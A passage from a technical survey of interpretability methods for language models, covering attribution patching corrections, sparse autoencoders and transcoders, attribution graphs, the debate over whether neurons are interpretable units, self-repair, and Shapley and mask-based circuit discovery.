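Zhang and Wang also report smaller errors than AtP\* for attention heads in Pythia-410M, 1.0% compared with 2.9%. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its GradDrop step as removing gradients from units whose activation region changes. The original GradDrop blocks gradients one layer at a time, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the original AtP\* works.

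### Predicting which estimates are unreliable

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score, which is higher for *less* reliable estimates, is

*R* = |½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / |first-order estimate|

For *a*², the score is 1/2, and the error is indeed half the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate.

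In a test on attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the units, including 89% of those whose estimates had errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged units had errors that large, so most flags were false alarms.

The proposed method computes the score for every unit and corrects only the flagged ones. This selection can save compute only if the correction uses several steps. The score already contains the second-order term used in a one-step correction, so applying that correction requires only an addition.

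The amount of computation also depends on whether the researcher computes the term separately for each unit. Zhang and Wang describe computing all units' corrections with one joint Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes. But a joint product also includes interactions between units. For example, if *y* = A × B, and A moves from 2 to 0 while B moves from 1 to 0, attribution patching correctly estimates that changing A alone changes *y* by −2. The joint product would add 1 to this estimate, giving −1, which is wrong for A alone.

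Separate Hessian-vector products avoid this problem, but they can take longer than measuring the effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that one product on Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the exact measurements ran in batches. The paper proposes a different approach.

### Learning the errors from exact measurements

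The new method, Guided-AP, uses activation patching on a few units to correct the estimates for the rest. It relies on the observation that many units' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. For the neurons of one MLP layer, the procedure is:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and measure eight from each group exactly.
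3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates and add it to the estimate for every neuron without an exact measurement.
4. Measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly, using the remaining 192 measurements.

The median limits the influence of a few very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the correction is their median, 0.02, whereas their mean would be about 0.10.

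Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to exactly measure the effects that had the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on the indirect object task, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

The median has to be calculated from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used only neurons with large estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

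The absolute improvement is small because attribution patching was already fairly accurate for these neurons. The next table covers 30 groups of indirect object prompts in Gemma-2-9B. The error in it is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
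| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Four-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.52 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. On the other two tasks, exact patching took at most about half as long as the four-step correction. Guided-AP was more accurate than either Hessian correction and much faster. But Guided-AP and exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates for less important ones.

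A second version measures each attention head's average error on earlier prompts of the same task and adds it to the head's average estimate on new prompts. With 1,600 exact measurements per model and task, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues link this increase to their having prioritised heads with large estimates on each prompt, which means a head's measured errors may differ from its errors on other prompts. Where the correction helps, they project that it saves enough computation to make up for the initial measurements after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

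Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang wrote both 2026 papers, the second with Minxing Zheng, so Guided-AP's results are not an independent check on the earlier analysis. Neither paper cites a replication by another group.

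## Choosing the unit: neurons, learned features and attribution graphs

Even an exact measurement of a neuron's influence can be hard to interpret if the neuron serves several purposes. Suppose two neurons carry two features, P and Q, and the output depends only on P:

N₁ = P + Q

N₂ = P − Q

*y* = (N₁ + N₂) / 2 = P

On an input where P is 0 and Q is 1, ablating each neuron and each feature gives:

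| Set to 0 | N₁ | N₂ | *y* | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 | |
| N₁ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| N₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| P | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons influence the output, although neither feature does. The measurements for the neurons are correct, but setting N₁ to 0 moves P to −0.5 as well as lowering Q to 0.5, so the effect comes from P, which was absent from the input.

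A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. If this is right, researchers need to find the features before they can measure the features' influence.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation **h** as a few active features out of many. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In its basic form, it computes

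**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ)

**ĥ** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b**

Here *f*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, **v**ᵢ is the direction that the feature stands for, and **ĥ** is the reconstruction of **h**. Training minimises

|**h** − **ĥ**|² + *λ* × (sum of the feature activations)

The second term pushes most features to zero on any given input. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

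A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP. This makes influence easier to trace. With autoencoders, the path from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it still runs through all the MLP's neurons. Each transcoder feature instead reads from and writes to the residual stream directly, with only one nonlinear step in between.

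Researchers choose the number of features, and their choice affects the measured influence. With more features, a general feature may split into several specific ones. If a feature has an effect of 6 on every input where it is active, and a larger autoencoder replaces it with three features that are each active on a third of those inputs, each of the three has an average effect of 2 across all of those inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as a sign that the learned features may not match the network's own structure, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Transcoders and similar methods train wider layers, often with different nonlinear functions, to replace parts of the network, so the replacement can perform computations that the original architecture couldn't.

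### Keeping the reconstruction error as a unit

Marks and colleagues (2024) combined sparse autoencoders with attribution patching to find what they call sparse feature circuits. Since the reconstruction is never perfect, they write each activation as

**h** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + **ε**

where **ε** is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They treat this error as a unit of its own. If ∇*M* is the gradient of the metric with respect to **h**, and a prime marks the value on the other input, the first-order estimates are

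effect of feature *i* = (*f*ᵢ′ − *f*ᵢ) × (**v**ᵢ · ∇*M*)

effect of the error = (**ε**′ − **ε**) · ∇*M*

These estimates add up to the attribution patching score for the whole activation, because the changes in the features and the error add up to the change in **h**. If the whole activation scores −8 and the features together account for −6, the error accounts for the other −2, which would be missing without the error unit.

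To score a connection between two features, Marks and colleagues multiply the change in the earlier feature by the gradient of the later feature with respect to the earlier one, and then by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later feature. As with edge attribution patching, the score estimates an effect on the output, not on the later feature.

On subject–verb agreement, circuits built from learned features needed far fewer units than circuits built from neurons to reproduce most of the models' behaviour. But removing the residual stream's error units from the feature circuits sharply reduced performance. Although the features were easier to interpret than the neurons, some of the information that the models used was still in the error units, which nobody could interpret.

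In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the advantage of learned features over neurons. They find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they use gradients to trace circuits of neurons. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had used the individual numbers in each layer's output, which mix the contributions of many hidden units, whereas Arora and colleagues use the hidden units themselves.

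### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced the current version in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The procedure is:

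1. Run the prompt through the original model. Save the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the transcoder's error at each layer and token position.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and add the saved errors back.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their saved values. On this prompt, the output is now identical to the original model's.
4. Compute the weight of the connection between each pair of active features, counting only routes that don't pass through another feature.
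5. Remove the features and connections that contribute least to the output.
6. Group related features, form a hypothesis about what they do, and test it by changing them in the original model.

Step 3 is what makes the weights easy to calculate. With the attention patterns and divisors fixed, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants, so a feature's input is a plain sum:

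weight of *s* → *t* = (activation of *s*) × (amount that one unit of *s* adds to the input of *t*)

input of *t* = sum of the weights into *t* + constant

The graph also has units for the token embeddings, the transcoder's errors and the output logits. An error unit has connections to later units but none from earlier ones, because the transcoder can't be used to trace where the error came from.

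In the two-unit example, B = ReLU(A − 1), *y* = 3B + A and A is 2. The graph's weight from A to B is 2, which together with the constant −1 gives B's input of 1. The weights into *y* are 3 from B and 2 from A, which add up to the output of 5. Setting A to 0 lowers B by only 1, because B can't fall below zero, so the weight of 2 measures how much A contributes to B's input rather than how much B would change without A.

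To decide what to remove, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute size of each weight by the total absolute size of all the weights into the same unit, then follow these shares back from the output. In the example, *y* gets 60% of its input from B and 40% from A. All of B's input comes from A, apart from the constant, so A's total influence is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. Because the method uses absolute sizes, a feature whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel still has a high total influence and stays in the graph, whereas attribution patching could miss it. Removing features with low total influence typically made the graphs about ten times smaller and reduced the behaviour they explained by about a fifth.

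### How well the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to features that promote "Austin", and a direct route also ran from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the result matched the graph's prediction and the intervention wasn't used to build the graph.

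The researchers report that, by their own judgment, attribution graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers add that even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model does on a prompt.

The error units are one reason for this. Without the corrections in step 2, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. With the corrections, the output always matches on the prompt under study, but this is little evidence that the features reproduce the model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested that by making the same change to a feature in both the replacement and the original model. The effects were similar in the next layer but diverged in later layers as small differences built up. Long chains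 of influence in a graph are therefore less reliable than single connections.

The researchers often intervene strongly to get a clear effect, setting features to negative multiples of their original activations. These features are never negative in normal runs, so the interventions have the same weakness as any test that uses unnatural activations.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, the graph would include the name movers copying "John" to the end of the sentence. It would leave out the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' queries, which explains why the name movers copied "John" and not "Mary".

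Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. They use the fact that an attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is approximately a sum of features. The blogger nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, uses a similar decomposition in an attempt to replace all of GPT-2 with transcoders. One transcoder learns features for the queries and another for the keys, with about 10 to 20 active per token. The score between two positions then splits into one contribution for each pair of features:

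contribution of query feature *i* and key feature *j* = *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ × (**u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ) / 8

where *a* is a feature's activation, **u** is the direction that it adds to the query or key, and 8 is a scaling constant in GPT-2. If the activations are 4 and 6 and the product of the directions is 2, the pair adds 4 × 6 × 2 / 8 = 6 to the score.

This explains the score, but not the effect of the softmax applied to it. Suppose the position's score is 12 higher than that of the only alternative. If removing the pair reduces this lead to 6, the attention weight falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.998. A pair that accounts for half of the lead may therefore have almost no influence on what the head copies. Bushnaq and colleagues add that Kamath and colleagues' approach doesn't divide attention layers into functional units, which may span several heads.

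### Why explaining a graph is not explaining the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a fully understood attribution graph would not explain the network's computation. An attribution graph records how strongly one unit influenced another on a given input. Unlike a computational graph, it doesn't contain the functions that turn earlier values into later ones, so calculating the output requires going back to the model. They apply this criticism to their own attribution graphs too, which connect pieces of a network's weights instead of learned features.

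Suppose a second network is the same as the two-unit example except that B = A − 1, without the ReLU. When A is 2, every value and connection weight is the same in both networks, so they have the same attribution graph. When A is 0, the first network gives *y* = 0 and the second gives *y* = −3. The graph at A = 2 therefore isn't enough to predict what happens when A changes.

They also mention that gradient attributions can get the size of an influence wrong, for example by underestimating it when attention is saturated. That problem is separate from the one in the example above, where the weights are exactly right as contributions to each unit's input but the graph is still compatible with two different functions.

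The argument seems right about any graph that contains only weights, but it applies less strongly to graphs built from transcoders. The researcher who built the transcoder knows each feature's constant and nonlinear function, and could use them to recalculate B for a new value of A. The researcher still wouldn't know how the attention patterns, divisors and errors would change, since the graph takes these from a single run. Ameisen and colleagues also examined prompt-independent connections between features, which come closer to describing a function. But many of the largest such connections join features that are rarely active together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter.

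Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of information flow. They have also begun to study how the pieces of weights they identify interact at each neuron's nonlinear function. Their preliminary results in a 67-million-parameter language model suggest that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but the researchers describe this as far from definitive.

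A connection weight applies to one input, and it can't replace an intervention for estimating what would happen if the earlier unit took another value.

### Whether neurons need replacing at all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the reason for learning features. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons and that most neurons in modern networks already have one main function. Cammarata had helped establish the older view. He and others took a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks the neuron detects V shapes.

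He attributes most of the remaining cases to neurons branching out as they learn. For example, one neuron detected "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These uses look unrelated unless one knows how they developed.

The main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He notes that these estimates depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one function, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two.

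The essay contrasts this with a 2023 OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model have one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer, and the difference is far too large to come from sampling error. But the tools and the standard for success also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from better explanations and how much from a looser definition.

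Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this definition one of his main objections. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that researchers could be sure they had fully explained a neuron. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

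### Evidence from ablating and describing neurons

Goodfire's promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues tested neurons by their causal role as well as by the text that activates them.

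They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each forward pass, which increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's uses according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use it. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, they used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because even a vague description would exclude most random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone.

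The sparsity result depends on which neurons the researcher counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when this expert is included, not 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss.

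inneratom-ai also applied this limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
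| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These results concern how many neurons a model uses, and don't test whether 90% of them have one main job. The author has announced a separate study of that claim.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer evidence that bears more directly on influence. They judge a neuron by what it adds to the model's output, and test this by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention John.

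In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron could still have several unrelated functions, as long as it usually performs one at a time. Neurons may therefore be adequate units for measuring influence on a single prompt, where the measured effect would usually belong to one function. An average over many prompts would still mix the functions.

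### What clean neurons would change

If neurons are suitable units, researchers can measure influence in the original network. They don't need to replace part of it with a transcoder, which would introduce reconstruction error and might work differently from the part it replaces. A connection between two neurons also doesn't depend on how many features someone chose to train.

The methods for estimating influence would still have the same weaknesses. Even if A and B in the two-unit example each had one clear meaning, attribution patching would still estimate A's effect as −8 when it is −5. A description of what activates a neuron also doesn't give the size of its effect on another neuron.

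Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, the neurons' effects would not necessarily be independent. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Measuring them one at a time could therefore make each look unimportant.

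## When units substitute for each other or act together

The effects of single units need not add up to the effect of changing them together. Suppose an output depends on two units, *p* and *q*:

*y* = min(1, *p* + *q*)

If both units are 1, this works like the earlier OR gate. Setting either one to 0 leaves *y* at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers *y* to 0.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is one way to divide the joint effect of −1 between the units. It removes the units one after another, records how much each removal changes the output, and averages over all possible orders:

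| Order of removal | Change when *p* goes | Change when *q* goes |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, then *q* | 0 | −1 |
| *q*, then *p* | −1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The 0 is the change in *y* from removing only *p*. The −1 is the change from removing *p* when *q* is already gone. The −0.5 is *p*'s share of the joint effect, though removing *p* never changes *y* by that amount.

Separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. In the earlier example, where B = ReLU(A − 1) and *y* = 3B + A, setting A to 0 changes *y* by −5 and setting B to 0 changes it by −3, but setting both to 0 changes it by only −5. A's effect already includes the −3 that passes through B. The Shapley values are −3.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so B gets half the credit for the −3 that A causes through it. The Shapley value is therefore a poor estimate of how much *y* would change without A.

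### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In the first example, *q* keeps its value when *p* disappears. In language models, later units often change their values and partly make up for the missing unit, an effect researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers at once from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found the eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, while the others did other things, such as tracking the subject of each clause.

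Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would favor networks with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's outputs in turn with those from 15 other prompts.

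In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the most likely token. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrew its severed heads. At the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, this effect and the reduced suppression by late MLP layers (described earlier) together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention layer that directly adds 2 to a logit would then appear to add only about 0.6 when ablated.

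### Self-repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens when only one attention head is missing and the text is not limited to a single task. They ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens of general text for most models, and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

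If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore don't give one overall percentage.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor falls to *S*′ and everything that remains counts for more:

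change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other unit has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. Zero ablation can distort the divisor the most, which is another reason to avoid it.

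They also traced repair to individual neurons that normally offset part of a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, they examined the cases where its direct effect was largest. In over 40% of these, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect, though which neuron did so varied between prompts.

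Rushing and Nanda suggest that networks repair damage they never experience in use because many layers correct whatever is still wrong in the draft answer held in the residual stream. A backup head would then copy the name because no earlier head has done so. One result from GPT-2 small supports this: the backup heads began copying names when they were given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

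### Newer measurements of self-repair

Two studies suggest that much of this opposition is present before any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly reverse the previous layer's output in ordinary runs in five of the seven model families they tested. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer would therefore also remove the correction, and the layer would look less influential than its output suggests. But the pattern is absent in GPT-2, where self-repair was first found, so it can't explain all self-repair.

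Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is not a response to damage at all. They used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their normal values (*λ* = 1) to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer (*λ* = −1). At each step, they measured how much a later unit supported the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

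contribution of the later unit = *c* + *γλ*

Suppose *c* is 1 and *γ* is −1. The unit contributes 0 in the normal run, 1 when the core neurons are halfway reversed and 2 when they are fully reversed. It follows the same rule throughout, although it looks like a backup that switches on after damage. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit counteracted the core neurons.

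The lines also predicted the results for values of *λ* that Ahmad and colleagues hadn't used to fit them, but these lay between the fitted values, so any smooth curve might have done as well. The study covers one task, and its units came from a search for units that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The study is good evidence that a fixed rule can produce apparent self-repair, but weaker evidence that this is the only mechanism. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

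Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these mechanisms by splitting the loss at the output into four parts:

loss in logit difference = direct contribution removed − reduced suppression − net response of other units − normalisation

"Reduced suppression" means that heads that normally lower the correct name's score, such as the negative name movers, lower it less after the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest name-copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other units supplied 0.51 of this and reduced suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

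The amount recovered depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model has more suppression to release.

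In a second experiment, they prevented the repair by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal repair | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

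Judging by ordinary ablation, the heads in Pythia-410M would seem to harm the task slightly, although they contribute 0.80 logits. In Pythia-12B, holding the backup heads fixed increased the loss by 0.30, even though the net response of all attention heads outside the removed and suppressing groups was only 0.07. The larger model still has protective responses, but opposing changes in other heads may largely cancel them.

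All these results come from the indirect object task, and the trend may not hold for other tasks. Where it does, ablation understates the importance of heads more in small models than in large ones, so ablation results are hard to compare across model sizes.

Self-repair can also change during training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked one name mover head during fine-tuning on the indirect object task, and its self-repair grew steadily at first and then changed abruptly. This is a preliminary result for a single head, but it means that a change in an ablation score during training might reflect a change in repair rather than in what the head contributes.

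### Measuring interactions and Shapley values

To find units that substitute for each other, a researcher can remove them in pairs and calculate

interaction of *p* and *q* = effect of removing both − effect of removing *p* − effect of removing *q*

For *y* = min(1, *p* + *q*), the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. For an AND gate, *y* = *p* × *q*, removing either unit or both changes *y* by −1, so the interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. When the units support the output, a negative interaction means that they can replace each other, while a positive one means that they need each other or that one acts through the other.

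Ahmad and colleagues found such interactions in the models with two core neurons. When they weakened both neurons slightly, the later units' responses changed by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each neuron alone. Independent influences would have added up exactly. When only one neuron was weakened, the other probably still carried much of the signal.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. It is possible to test every pair, but pairwise tests can't reveal larger groups of substitutes. For example, if *y* = min(1, *p* + *q* + *r*) and all three units are 1, removing any one or two of them has no effect, so all pairwise interactions are zero. The output changes only when all three are removed. Stopping at pairs therefore means assuming that no such groups matter.

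Shapley values include groups of every size, but the number of possible orders is far too large to try them all. Researchers instead estimate the values by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the units.
2. Ablate the units one after another in that order, leaving earlier ones ablated.
3. Record how much the metric changes at each step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each unit.

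In the two-unit example, each sample for *p* is either 0 or −1, so 100 random orders produce an estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. Each order gives one sample for every unit. The random-subset test that accompanies AtP\* is similar, but it keeps the average share of ablated units fixed instead of going through the whole network.

Sampling assumes that the network still behaves sensibly with many units ablated at once. On average, about half of the other units are already ablated when sampling reaches a given unit. A Shapley value for one head of a language model therefore mostly reflects the head's effect in badly damaged versions of the network, whose activations may be unlike those in any normal run.

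### Learning which units to keep

Another approach is to search for a small set of units that preserves the behaviour. Each unit gets a mask *m* between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation *a* with a replacement value *a*′:

masked activation = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *a*′

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together, while the network's weights stay fixed, to minimise

average difference between the full and masked outputs + *λ* × (sum of the masks)

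Here *λ* is the penalty for keeping a unit. The difference is often the KL divergence, but for *y* = min(1, *p* + *q*) we can use the squared error, with replacement values of 0 and *λ* = 0.1:

| Units kept | *y* | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *p* only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *q* only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

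When units can substitute for each other, the best solution keeps only one, and which one depends on the masks' starting values or on chance. A mask of 0 therefore means that the network can produce the behaviour without that unit, provided the kept units remain. The unit may still have influence in the full network. A mask of 1 doesn't show how strong an influence is.

Setting both masks to 0.5 would also give a total of 0.1, but the researcher wouldn't know which unit to keep. Mask methods therefore usually draw the masks at random during training, so that most values are exactly 0 or 1, and learn the probability of keeping each unit. If *p* and *q* each have a 50% chance of being kept, both are missing a quarter of the time and the average total rises to 0.35, so training favours always keeping one of them.

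Subnetwork probing puts masks on whole units or, in its original form, on individual weights. With masks on whole units, it treats each unit as either important or unimportant, regardless of which later units receive its output. Edge pruning puts masks on connections, so a head can pass its normal output to one unit and a replacement value to another. This describes the circuit more precisely but requires many more masks.

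These methods adjust the masks together, so they can find an AND gate whose inputs seem to have no effect when restored one at a time. But they usually learn one set of masks for a whole data set, which assumes that the same units matter on every input. The result also depends on *λ*, the replacement values and the starting masks. Researchers can also train masks against adversarial ablations (discussed below) to look for substitutes that the chosen set leaves out.

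### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the table above, *p* alone and *q* alone are equally good circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how common this is in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers deleted everything outside each candidate and found 85 that still gave the correct answer on every test input. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

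They repeated the test with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit passed if it gave the right yes-or-no answer, even if its numerical output differed from the full network's, and two circuits may differ only in an unimportant connection. But Méloux and colleagues also used a stricter test, which checks whether interventions on the network have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms for XOR passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the same network.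 The researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models.

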